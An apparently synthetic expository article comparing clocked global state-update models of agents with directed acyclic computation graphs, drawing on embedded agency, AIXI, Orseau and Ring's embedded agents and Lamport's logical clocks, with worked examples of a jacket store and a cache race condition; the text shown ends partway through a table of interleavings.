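# Directed acyclic graph models of agents versus global state-update models

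## Two ways to describe an agent made of parts

In the theory of agents, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it towards some end. The usual example is a person, but a company, an organism or a computer program can also qualify. To reason about an agent mathematically, a theorist needs a model of how the agent and its surroundings change, of which there are two broad kinds. A *global state-update model* has one complete state for everything, and a rule replaces that state with the next at each step of a shared clock. A *computation graph* is a network of local computations with no clock, ordered only by which computations use the results of others. The two models are nearly equivalent for an agent that senses, thinks and acts in strict turn, but the choice starts to matter when an agent's parts work in parallel on different information.

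A company is an agent of this kind. John Wentworth (2022), in *Distributed Decisions*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a cashier who sees and hears customers in a store and sells them things, while a marketing editor adjusts the wording of an advertisement. Each decides mostly on *local information*, which reaches that person and mostly goes no further. For example, the cashier does not know how many people clicked on yesterday's ad, and the editor does not hear a customer ask for a smaller size.

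### The company as one state

A *state* is a complete list of the facts that affect what happens next. An *update rule* takes one state and returns the next. For example, the list might have only two entries, the number of jackets in stock and the number of the current ad draft, and the rule might be "sell one jacket and move on to the next draft". From (5, 1) the rule gives (4, 2), then (3, 3). A realistic list would also include the cash in the till, what the cashier has just heard and the figures on the editor's screen. However long the list is, the whole company has a definite state at every tick.

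Wentworth first applies this picture to a single human. Roughly every 100 milliseconds, observations flow in from the eyes and ears, the brain updates its model of the world, and decisions flow out as muscle movements. He adds that this is not very accurate even for a human. It is much less accurate for the company, because the company has no central store of knowledge that every observation updates and every decision draws on.

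That objection combines two separable assumptions, a shared clock and a central store. A modeller could write down a single state for the whole company and still choose a rule under which the cashier's next move depends only on the entries for the counter. This model has a shared clock but doesn't assume shared knowledge, so evidence that employees know different things does not by itself count against a global state.

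### The company as a network

For the second description, take one day at a company that sells one kind of jacket, and name six quantities:

- P, the price that head office sets
- Q, the number of customers who come in to buy a jacket
- S, the takings at the till
- K, the click figures for yesterday's ad
- A, the text of the new ad, which mentions the price
- R, the day's revenue from the store and from online orders

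Arrows run from P and Q to S, from P and K to A, and from S and A to R. The result is a *directed acyclic graph*. It is directed because each arrow points one way, and acyclic because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Today's revenue would create a loop if it helped set today's price, but it can help set tomorrow's price without creating one, because tomorrow's price is a separate node. Each node stands for one *event*, a single execution of one local computation, such as adding up the till or writing the ad.

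What happens at a node is the business of a *structural equation*, the rule that computes one variable from its direct causes and a noise term. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) gives the general form as

$$X_j = f_j(X_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}, U_j),$$

where pa(j) stands for the parents of node j, the nodes with an arrow into it, and U_j for influences from outside the graph. In the standard version the noise terms are independent of one another. For the till, the equation could be S = P × Q + U, with U as the cashier's errors in giving change. At a price of 20 dollars, with three customers and one dollar too much handed back, the takings are 59 dollars. The equation contains no time step. It does need its inputs, so anyone computing the day's results must start from the nodes without parents and work along the arrows. Given the background values, an acyclic set of equations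 has exactly one solution, a point that *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on revising causal models, builds into its definitions.

An *intervention* replaces one structural equation with a fixed value. Suppose the till jams and the store takes no money all day. The modeller replaces the equation for S with S = 0 and removes the arrows from P and Q into S. *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) gives the same procedure and stresses that every other equation stays unchanged. The change affects only what lies downstream of S, which is R, so the price, the customers and the ad stay as they were. Intervening differs from observing a zero. An accountant who finds a zero in the books and doesn't know about the jam will suspect that no customers came, while one who knows about the jam learns nothing about customers from the zero.

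The recipe assumes modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change without changing the others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats this assumption as foundational to the study of causality, but it can fail for a given graph. For example, if the editor hears about the jam and rewrites the ad to push online orders, then S influences A, and the graph above is missing an arrow from S to A.

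The two descriptions also order events differently. A *total order* puts every pair of events in sequence, like customers in a single queue, while a *partial order* leaves some pairs unordered. The graph puts setting the price before adding up the till and writing the ad, and it puts the revenue after both, but it doesn't order the till and the ad relative to each other. Leaving them unordered is a weaker claim than saying they happened at the same moment, and Wentworth's case against a single timeline depends on that difference. A shared clock assigns every event a tick, so for any two events, either one is earlier or both have the same tick.

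Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them doesn't help predict the other. Suppose head office tosses a coin each morning to set the price at 20 or 25 dollars. Someone who reads "only 25 dollars" in the ad will expect higher takings at the till, but the ad adds nothing to that prediction if they already know the price. The ad text and the takings are therefore dependent when the price is unknown, and conditionally independent given the price.

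A *Markov blanket* extends this to a whole region of the graph. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside the region independent of those outside it. If the region is the store, consisting of Q and S, its blanket is P, A and R. The price belongs there because it feeds into the takings, and the revenue because the takings feed into it. The ad belongs there because, once the revenue is known, the ad provides information about the store. For example, if the day's revenue was high and the ad was weak, the takings must have been high. Once all three blanket variables are known, the click figures, the only remaining variable, provide no further information about the store.

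So the store's blanket includes a piece of text that the cashier has never seen, stored on a computer in another building. This is a good reason to be careful when someone proposes a Markov blanket as the edge of an agent. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue more generally in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a blanket, in its original use, is a property of nodes in a model, and that treating it as a physical boundary requires further assumptions that the mathematics does not supply.

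### Agents inside their world

Wentworth's interest in parts comes from *embedded agency*, the study of how an agent can reason and act when it is a physical part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the subject with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as indivisible.

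Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no function that takes her actions as inputs, because the action she chooses is itself a fact about that world. She is smaller than her surroundings, so she cannot hold an exact model of them. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, so she can study herself, change herself and break down from within.

Most formal theories of rational action describe Alexei. The survey's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot exist inside any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that, as a result, when one AIXI agent's surroundings include another, the true environment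 falls outside the class the agent considers, and proofs that assume the truth lies within that class no longer apply.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties of being Emmy into four problem areas, which depend on her having parts to very different degrees.

*Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. An agent with a large goal may create a *subagent*, a part that can itself be described as choosing, and give it a smaller goal. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a house-building agent starts a subagent that cares only about stairs. That smaller goal gives the subagent no reason to stop when more stairs would spoil the house.

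*Robust delegation* is the problem of producing a successor, or a more capable later self, that still pursues the original agent's goals. Parts matter here because an agent can improve itself only if it has parts to rearrange.

*Decision theory* here is the problem of defining what it means to choose the best action when there is no function from actions to outcomes. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that must take either 5 or 10 dollars and has access to its own code. Under certain conditions it takes the 5, because it finds a valid proof that if it takes the 10 it gets nothing. The proof is valid only because the program never takes the 10, and in logic a false condition implies anything. Being made of parts adds to the problem, because Emmy may have to reason about impossible arrangements of her own parts to work out what would happen if she acted differently.

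*Embedded world-models* is the problem of forming good beliefs about a world too large to fit in one's head. It arises mainly because the agent is smaller than its world, which would be true even of an agent with no internal structure, if such an agent could think.

According to the survey, the four areas overlap and belong to one underlying puzzle, so this ranking is a matter of degree. Still, three of the four involve parts in some way, so a theory of embedded agents needs a way to describe parts.

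A theory can place an agent inside its environment and still describe the world as a sequence of global states, without using a computation graph. In AIXI, the agent and environment take turns. At each time step, the agent sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. Demski and Garrabrant criticize the separation between agent and environment, but not the turn-taking. Other work on embedded agents deliberately keeps a global state. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as one large computation that also simulates the agent, with the environment's state transitions carrying out each step of the agent's program.

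### The question

Wentworth's short post *Against Time in Agent Models* (May 2022) addresses the second decision. It opens the series *Basic Foundations for Agent Models* and draws on distributed programming, where many computers work in parallel and no common clock fixes the order of their steps. Wentworth proposes modeling an agent and its environment as one computation graph and treating part of that graph as the agent. His first guess at the boundary is a Markov blanket, which he admits is imperfect. He also treats "computation graph" and "causal model" as the same thing, but under the definitions above this is right only when each node's result depends on nothing except its inputs and independent noise.

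Some theorists of biology share Wentworth's suspicion that a fixed rule over a fixed list of states is the wrong place to start. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) want to describe how a living thing keeps rebuilding itself. They use an asynchronous network of probabilistic dependencies whose overall distribution changes with context and history. Unlike Wentworth, they want time to play a larger part in the model, and they object that the abstract diagrams biologists use for self-maintenance leave it out.

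The two kinds of model make different assumptions, and some conclusions about an agent depend on them. A global state-update model assumes that a complete state exists at every tick and that every event has a place on one clock. Many versions also assume that each decision can draw on the whole state. A computation graph assumes that someone can divide what happens into separate local computations, that the arrows include every influence of one on another, and that no chain of influence forms a loop.

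Some statements about the company are true in both models, such as that a higher price raised the takings from the same three customers. Others depend on the model. Any run of the clocked model determines whether the editor finished before the cashier, but the graph does not. The graph can also mislead, because a reader would conclude from the missing arrow between the editor and the cashier that the editor's work cannot affect the cashier's, which is false if the two have lunch together. We can also ask whether larger claims hold in both models, including claims about where an agent ends, how its parts decide, whether anyone can study those parts separately, and whether a model of an agent has to assume time.

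## The global state-update model

In its simplest form, a global state-update model has one agent and one environment. At tick t the environment is in state s_t and the agent has memory m_t. The agent receives an observation o_t = O(s_t) and chooses an action a_t = π(o_t, m_t), where π is its *policy*, the rule that picks actions. Two update functions then produce the next tick:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = u(o_t, m_t).$$

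T updates the environment and u updates the memory. The pair (s_t, m_t) is the global state, because together with the four functions it determines everything that happens afterwards. If the environment is random, T returns a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state.

### One tick, and what it assumes

The agent is the manager of the jacket store. Every morning she counts the jackets on the rail and orders as many as have gone since yesterday's count. Deliveries arrive immediately, and customers buy three jackets a day. Suppose the rail holds 5 jackets and she remembers counting 7 yesterday.

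1. She counts the jackets and observes 5.
2. She compares 5 with the remembered 7 and orders 2.
3. The store gains 2 jackets and loses 3, which leaves 4.
4. Her memory changes from 7 to 5.

The global state has gone from (5, 7) to (4, 5). The same rule then gives (2, 4).

This calculation assumes a single clock. Every count, order and sale belongs to a numbered day, and the store waits while the manager thinks, however long that takes. This waiting can hide how much time the agent needs to compute. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would compute forever and never act if someone tried to build it. They describe a remedy from Stuart Russell's work on bounded optimality, in which the agent's program runs for a fixed time per tick, say 0.01 seconds, and the agent takes a default action if the program has not finished.

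The calculation also assumes that both updates read the old state. If the manager overwrote her memory before working out the order, she would compare 5 with 5, order nothing and end the day with 2 jackets instead of 4.

The interface is also fixed. The manager receives only the count and sends out only the order. Nothing in the store can change her memory or her ordering rule, or remove her from the job.

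Finally, the state has to be complete. The number of jackets alone is not enough, because a store with 5 jackets ends the day with 4 if the manager remembers 7, but with 2 if she remembers 5. Adding her memory to the state fixes this. In a real store, the modeller would have to keep adding entries, such as the weather and the customers' moods, and assume that the list eventually ends.

### What a complete state makes possible

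A complete state gives a process the *Markov property*, meaning that once the present state is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. It also gives "the situation now" an exact meaning, because two histories that end in the same state lead to the same situation.

Planning becomes much cheaper as a result. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The value of a state, meaning the most reward an agent can expect from there on, satisfies

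$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Dynamic programming* solves equations of this kind by working backwards from the end. Suppose a manager chooses between two orders on each of 30 days. There are about a billion possible sequences of orders. If the store can be in only 100 states, and each order leads to one known next state, then working backwards takes 30 × 100 × 2 = 6,000 small calculations. The saving comes from the Markov property, because plans that reach the same state by different routes can share everything that follows.

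Most agents do not see the whole state. A *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a rule for how they depend on the state. The agent can then plan with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and revise it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the season is equally likely to be busy or slow, and the store sells out on 80 percent of busy days and 20 percent of slow ones. After one sell-out, the manager's belief that the season is busy rises from 50 to 80 percent. Beliefs also have the Markov property, so dynamic programming still applies in principle, but there are infinitely many beliefs even with only two states. Control becomes even harder when several agents share the state and observe different parts of it.

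Hutter's interaction loop, in which AIXI and its environment take turns, does not require a compact state. Each action, observation and reward may depend on the whole history of the interaction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Markov decision processes are a special case of this loop. Conversely, a modeller can trivially turn the loop into a Markov decision process by treating the whole history as the state. But a history grows with every step and never recurs, so different routes no longer lead to the same state, and the saving from sharing states is lost.

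Demski and Garrabrant give AIXI's choice at tick k as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a universal computer U, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output these observations and rewards given these actions. To its left, maximizations and sums alternate, one pair for each tick up to the final tick m. At each tick, the agent picks its best action and averages over the possible replies. The definition of a good choice therefore includes the clock and the fixed interface.

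### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring object to the interface between agent and environment. It makes the agent immortal, because nothing in the environment can affect its program, and an agent that doesn't recognize that outside forces might alter its memory may take large risks. They move the agent into the environment in two stages. A *space-embedded* agent has its code and memory stored in the environment. At each tick it proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have, which may be different. A computer outside the environment, with unlimited power, still runs the code. For a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment also runs the code, so the agent has only the computing power its surroundings provide.

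The model no longer needs separate actions and observations, because the environment can write anything the agent would have observed straight into the agent's memory. What remains is a sequence of agents π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, where π now stands for the whole agent, and a probability ρ(π_{t+1} | π_{1:t}) that the environment produces a given next agent from the sequence so far. In the notation of Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the value of a sequence is

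$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t}) \big[ \gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1}) \big],$$

where u is now a utility function that scores sequences and γ_{t+1} is the weight of tick t+1. The best agent is the first program π₁ with the highest value, among programs up to a set length.

AIXI's formula maximizes at every tick, but this one maximizes only once, at the start. The environment produces everything that follows. Orseau and Ring accept that genuine choice therefore belongs to whatever wrote the first program, such as a team of programmers, and add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

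Their example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, and utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, the "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good first program has to cope with them. Suppose the next tick has weight 1/2, the one after it 1/4, and so on. A program whose heart survives each tick with probability 0.9 has a value of about 0.82, and one with probability 0.5 has about 0.33. The heart may also drift out of its original square. After the first few ticks, π_t may only pick out the part of the world that the utility function evaluates.

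This is very different from the manager and her fixed interface, but it still uses ticks. Hibbard objects that the framework provides no way to work out ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring concede that we know little about ρ for our own universe. They also show that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent, some environment gives that agent no reward and every other agent full reward.

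Self-reference is also disputed. An agent that calculates the effects of its own actions is also calculating the effects of that calculation. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by scoring every possible first program from outside and picking the best, which may or may not reason about itself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the problem from the agent's side. *New paper* (2014), the announcement of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that an agent can run into trouble if it treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the world. In one model based on formal logic, simple approaches fail in one of two ways. The agent may put off an important task forever, since each version can rely on a later one to do it. Or, as MIRI describes it, the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe change to its own code. The value equation therefore defines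 the best agent but doesn't explain how such an agent could reason.

### An agent as a region of the state

Orseau and Ring's equation allows almost any ρ, including one under which every part of the world affects every other part at once. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) restricts the environment so that influence is local. The state of its *universal-local environment* assigns a symbol to each of countably many positions, all but finitely many of which are blank. The environment is universal because its transitions can carry out any algorithm, and local because the next symbol at each position depends, under the same rule everywhere, only on that position and a finite boundary around it.

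For a finite region F, locality means that some boundary region b^k(F) is enough to predict F over k ticks:

$$T^{(k)}(\omega)|_F = T|_F^k\big(\omega|_F,\ \omega|_{b^k(F)}\big).$$

Here ω is the whole state and ω|_F is the part of it inside F. The left side updates the whole state k times and then restricts the result to F. The right side computes the same result from only F and its boundary. In the Game of Life, a cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its 8 neighbors. Predicting its value two ticks ahead requires 24 surrounding cells, and ten ticks ahead requires 440. The model has a complete global state and updates every cell at once, but influence spreads by at most one cell per tick. A global state is therefore compatible with parts that respond only to what is nearby. The local rule already contains the arrows of a graph, and unrolling the ticks would make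 them explicit.

An agent in such a world is an automaton with input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ, plus a policy and a memory update like those at the start of this section. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are exactly the boundary that matters over some number of ticks, b^k(Θ) = X, then the automaton faces a POMDP and acts as a policy with memory. So the standard model applies even in a world with no built-in division between agent and environment. One difference is that the POMDP's state is the whole grid, including the agent's own cells.

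This condition brings back the fixed interface that Orseau and Ring had removed. If a glider can reach the agent's internal cells from a position that doesn't count as input, the proof doesn't apply. The result covers agents that stay intact behind a known boundary, but doesn't explain how such agents form or fall apart. The agent may also need several ticks of the world to complete each of its own steps.

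Being inside the world limits the agent without any rule imposed from outside, because it has finitely many internal cells and so cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. The world around it has no such limit. Lewandowski and colleagues define *interactivity*, a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, as the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behavior, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behavior. An agent that repeats one action scores close to zero because its future is simple with or without the past. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because knowing its past doesn't shorten the program. To score high, an agent's future behavior must be complex but follow from its past behavior.

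They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Shortest programs are uncomputable in general, so their experiments use prediction errors instead. In a test where each agent observed only its own actions, deep networks with a common nonlinear component failed to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained it and did better with more layers. They describe the claim that interactivity measures adaptability as a speculative thesis.

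### An agent that predicts itself

An agent can be part of its world and still reason as though it were outside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* changes the beliefs instead of the physics. It defines a *universe* as a probability distribution over histories of alternating actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. A universe therefore describes both the agent's behavior and the environment's. The agent assigns prior weights to many candidate universes and combines them into a single prediction ρ. After history h and action a, the weight of universe λ becomes

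$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}.$$

The agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent revises its beliefs about the environment only when it receives a percept.

The *embedded best response* is the policy with the highest expected value under these beliefs:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{EBR}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\rho^{\pi}}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

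In ρ^π, actions come from the candidate policy π and percepts come from ρ(e | h a), the prediction of the next percept e given the history h and the action a.

The difference is clearest in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that considers its copy's choice independent of its own will defect, because defecting adds 1 to its reward whatever the copy does. For an embedded agent, cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and the agent expects it to match its choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected reward of 2p and defecting has one of 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above 3/4.

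This result depends on a contested choice of decision theory. The embedded best response follows *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. *Causal decision theory* treats the action as an intervention that does not change beliefs about which universe is real, and under it the agent would defect. The paper gives two reasons for using the evidential version: it allows new forms of cooperation, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. The first reason will not persuade someone who thinks defecting is rational. The paper also proves that an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent if its prior treats its own policy and the environment as independent, so the new behavior comes entirely from the link between the two.

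Self-prediction also creates a technical problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain it will not take an action cannot condition on taking it, because the calculation divides zero by zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that ρ gives every possible history and action nonzero probability. If ρ also always gives at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true universe gives, the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth. This second condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior or planning method changes the truth it is trying to learn. The paper constructs a class of universes for which the condition holds.

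Through all of this, the agent repeats the same cycle at each time step: it acts, observes and updates its beliefs.

### How much embedding a clock allows

In Demski and Garrabrant's account, none of the features that make Emmy an embedded agent involves time, so a model with a clock could in principle have all of them, though no single framework here does. Orseau and Ring use no fixed channels, and their agents run on the environment's resources and can change or die, but they don't explain how an agent would reason about itself. A universal-local environment precisely defines an agent that is smaller than its world and built from the same cells, but the agent's boundary must be known. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* covers self-reasoning most fully, but its best response requires planning over an infinite horizon, so it doesn't describe an agent that must fit inside its world.

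They also barely cover agents whose parts make their own decisions. A universal-local environment allows such an agent. For example, a modeller could put the cashier and the marketing editor on one grid as two automata with a thousand cells between them. In a world with the Game of Life's one-cell boundary, neither could affect the other during the first thousand ticks, which captures their separate information well. The clock would still order their steps, even though the order could not affect either of them during that time.

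## The computation graph and the argument against a single timeline

In the grid world, the clock orders steps whose order makes no difference. Wentworth's argument against a single timeline starts from a case where the order matters but nothing in the system determines it.

The case comes from distributed programming. A database has a field that contains the word "foo". A *cache*, a quick-access copy, is supposed to contain the same word. Two processes, meaning two running programs, work at the same time, and each has two steps:

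- 1a: process 1 overwrites the field with "bar"
- 1b: process 1 overwrites the cache with "bar"
- 2a: process 2 reads the field
- 2b: process 2 writes the word it read to the cache

Each process takes its own steps in order, but no rule sets the order of steps between the two processes. Wentworth describes a run in which process 2 reads "foo", process 1 completes both of its steps, and process 2 then writes "foo" to the cache. This leaves "bar" in the field and "foo" in the cache. Anyone who relies on the cache gets the wrong word, even though both programs ran as written.

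### The proof

No single timeline can represent exactly the orderings that the two programs guarantee. The programs do not guarantee whether 1a or 2a comes first, so a timeline would have to put both steps at the same moment. The same is true of 1b and 2a. But then 1a and 1b would also be at the same moment, even though 1a always comes before 1b. A partial order can represent the guarantees by putting 1a before 1b and 2a before 2b, and leaving the other four pairs unordered.

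The proof is about what the programs guarantee across all runs, and it shows that no single timeline can represent them all. Each run still has its own timeline, such as the one that ended with the wrong word in the cache. An *interleaving* is a complete sequence of all the events that respects the partial order, and these four events have six interleavings. Someone who prefers a global clock can therefore keep all six and add that each run follows one of them.

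Wentworth's claim that the directed acyclic graph is the "most general" structure for relationships of this kind is too strong. A programmer could repair the cache with a *lock*, which makes one process wait until the other has finished both steps. Only two of the six interleavings remain, and both leave the right word in the cache. No partial order allows exactly these two interleavings. If a partial order allows either process to go entirely first, it cannot order any step of one relative to any step of the other, so it also allows the other four interleavings, including the bad one.

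A graph also contains more information than the order it produces. If head office instructs a store manager, who instructs a cashier, then head office comes before the cashier in that order. Adding a direct arrow from head office to the cashier leaves the order unchanged, but it means head office can influence the cashier without going through the manager.

### Lamport's "happened before"

The argument is much older than Wentworth's post. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered processes that are separated in space and communicate by sending messages. He defined "happened before", written →, as the smallest relation that satisfies three conditions:

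1. If a and b are events in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

The relation a → b means that a could have affected b. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, so neither could have affected the other. Concurrent events can be hours apart. If the marketing editor finishes an ad at nine, the cashier makes a sale at five, and no message has passed between them in the meantime, the ad and the sale are concurrent.

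In his later notes on the paper, Lamport credits the idea to his knowledge of special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other. In relativity the order depends on possible signals, but Lamport counts only the messages that processes actually send, so that people can judge whether a system worked correctly by knowing only the events that occurred.

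He then numbers the events. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, and stamps every outgoing message with its current value. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the stamp if it isn't there already. For example, if the cashier's counter is at 3 and a message arrives from the editor stamped 10, the cashier numbers the receipt 11. Under these rules, if a → b, then a has a lower number than b.

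The converse cannot hold in general, so a lower number doesn't show that one event could have affected another. If it did, concurrent events would always have equal numbers, and an event concurrent with two successive events in another process would force those two to share a number. Lamport gave this argument 44 years before Wentworth did. *Vector clocks*, which Gordon Seidoh Worley mentions in a comment on Wentworth's post, preserve the information about which events could have affected which by keeping a separate count for every process.

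Lamport's partial order relates the events of a single run, while Wentworth's contains the orderings that the programs guarantee in every run. To fit the cache example into Lamport's scheme, we can treat the field and the cache as two more processes that handle requests one at a time. In the bad run, the field handles the read and then the overwrite, so the read "happened before" the overwrite in Lamport's sense. The programs do not guarantee that ordering, and it is reversed in other runs.

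Lamport extended the partial order to a total order by sorting all events by number and breaking ties with a fixed ranking of the processes. The resulting sequence is partly arbitrary, because the events determine only the partial order, but every process can work out the same sequence. Each process can then run its own copy of a *state machine*, a function that takes a command and a state and returns the next state. His example is a group of processes taking turns with a single resource, which is what a lock is for. In the later notes, he remarks that he has rarely met a reader who remembered that the paper discusses state machines.

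The paper this view of time comes from also shows how to build a global state-update model out of parts with no common clock. The drawback is the communication this requires. A process can carry out a command only once it knows every command with an equal or lower number from all the other processes, and if one process fails, the whole system halts. In a company run this way, the cashier would have to wait for word from the marketing editor before each sale.

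Lamport describes one way in which the numbers can mislead. A person makes a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on another computer. The second request may get the lower number, because the phone call is not an event in the system. A computation graph with a missing arrow fails in the same way. The friend could solve the problem by entering the number of the first request by hand. Otherwise the system needs physical clocks that satisfy

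$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\kappa} \le \mu,$$

where ε is a bound on how far apart two clocks can be, κ is the largest error in the rate at which a clock runs (about one part in a million for a crystal clock), and μ is a time shorter than any influence needs to get from one process to another.

If two computers are 3,000 kilometers apart, light takes 10 milliseconds to travel between them, so clocks that agree to within about 10 milliseconds are accurate enough never to contradict cause and effect. Lamport proves that regular messages can keep clocks within roughly d(2κτ + ξ) of one another, where d is the largest number of links between any two processes, κ is the maximum error in a clock's rate, τ is the time between messages, and ξ is the unpredictable part of a message's delay. With two links, a rate error of one part in a million, a message every 100 seconds and an unpredictable delay of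 1 millisecond, the bound is 2.4 milliseconds. A shared clock that respects cause and effect is therefore practical for many systems, although the order it gives concurrent events has no effect on anything.

### Turning a program into a graph

Computation graphs can describe the inside of a program as well as the traffic between programs. Wentworth worked this out in 2019 with the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from n down to 1:

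$$f(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n = 0 \\ n \times f(n-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each call to f becomes a block of nodes: the value of n, a test of whether n is 0, the result of the next call, the product, and the value that the call returns. The next call is another block of the same shape, with n − 1 in place of n. The full graph is infinite because every block contains a further call, but we can describe it finitely by describing one block and how it connects to the next. Wentworth calls this repetition a *symmetry* of the graph. The calculation still ends because the block in which n is 0 returns 1 without needing the result of the next call.

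We can use the graph to work out what f(5) would return if f(3) were 11. This is an ordinary intervention that sets the value returned by the f(3) block to 11. Then f(4) is 4 × 11 = 44 and f(5) is 5 × 44 = 220, instead of the usual 120. The value of f(2) is still 2, because it is upstream of f(3). Treated purely as a question in logic, the problem has no useful answer, because f(3) is in fact 6 and a false condition implies anything.

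The answer applies to this program, not to the factorial function in general. A program that looks up f(5) in a table returns 120 without computing f(3), so it has no f(3) node to intervene on. The name "f(3)" can also refer to more than one node. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A simple recursive program for the fifth number computes the third number twice, once directly and once while computing the fourth. If we set both results to 11, the program returns 23, but if we set only one of them, it returns 14. The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma has the same ambiguity, since changing one copy's choice makes defecting look better and changing both makes cooperating look better. The graph shows that the nodes are separate but does not determine which ones to change.

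In a physical system, the direction an engineer gives a causal arrow can depend on which quantity is held fixed. If an engineer connects a 1,000-ohm resistor to a supply that holds the voltage at 1 volt, a current of 1 milliamp flows, and the engineer will say that the voltage causes the current. If the same resistor is connected to a source that holds the current at 1 milliamp, the voltage across it is 1 volt, and the engineer will say that the current causes the voltage. The readings are identical in both cases, so the direction of the arrow can't be determined from the readings alone.

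Wentworth answers that the two circuits respond differently to an intervention. With a 2,000-ohm resistor, the first circuit stays at 1 volt and its current drops to half a milliamp, while the second stays at 1 milliamp and its voltage rises to 2 volts. The direction of the arrow therefore depends on the whole circuit, including the supply. The supply itself contains a causal loop, since it holds its output steady by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. An acyclic graph can represent this loop only by giving each measurement and each correction a separate node.

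How to learn such graphs from data is an open question. Wentworth would like a rule for graphs similar to AIXI's preference for shorter programs, but one in which a description gets shorter only by reusing a repeated block. It would reward the repetition in 123123123 but not the counting pattern in 123456789101112. One critic replied that repeated blocks can simulate any computer, so the rule would differ from AIXI's only by a constant. That may be right about predictions, but Wentworth also wants to use evidence from inside the system. Someone studying a program on a server could measure the voltages in the server's circuits as well as read the program's replies, and a theory that deals only with inputs and outputs has no natural place for the voltages.

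### When timing changes the result

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang noted that the cache example doesn't match the model it is meant to motivate. The timing of events doesn't matter in an ordinary causal model, which has independent noise, but the problem with the cache is that timing changes the result.

We can test this by going through the six interleavings.

| Order of steps | Word that process 2 reads | Last process to write to the cache | Final word in the cache |
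|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b, 2a, 2b | bar | 2 | bar |
| 1a, 2a, 1b, 2b | bar | 2 | bar |
| 1a, 2a, 2b, 1b | bar | 1 | bar |
| 2a, 1a, 1b, 2b | foo | 2 | **foo** |
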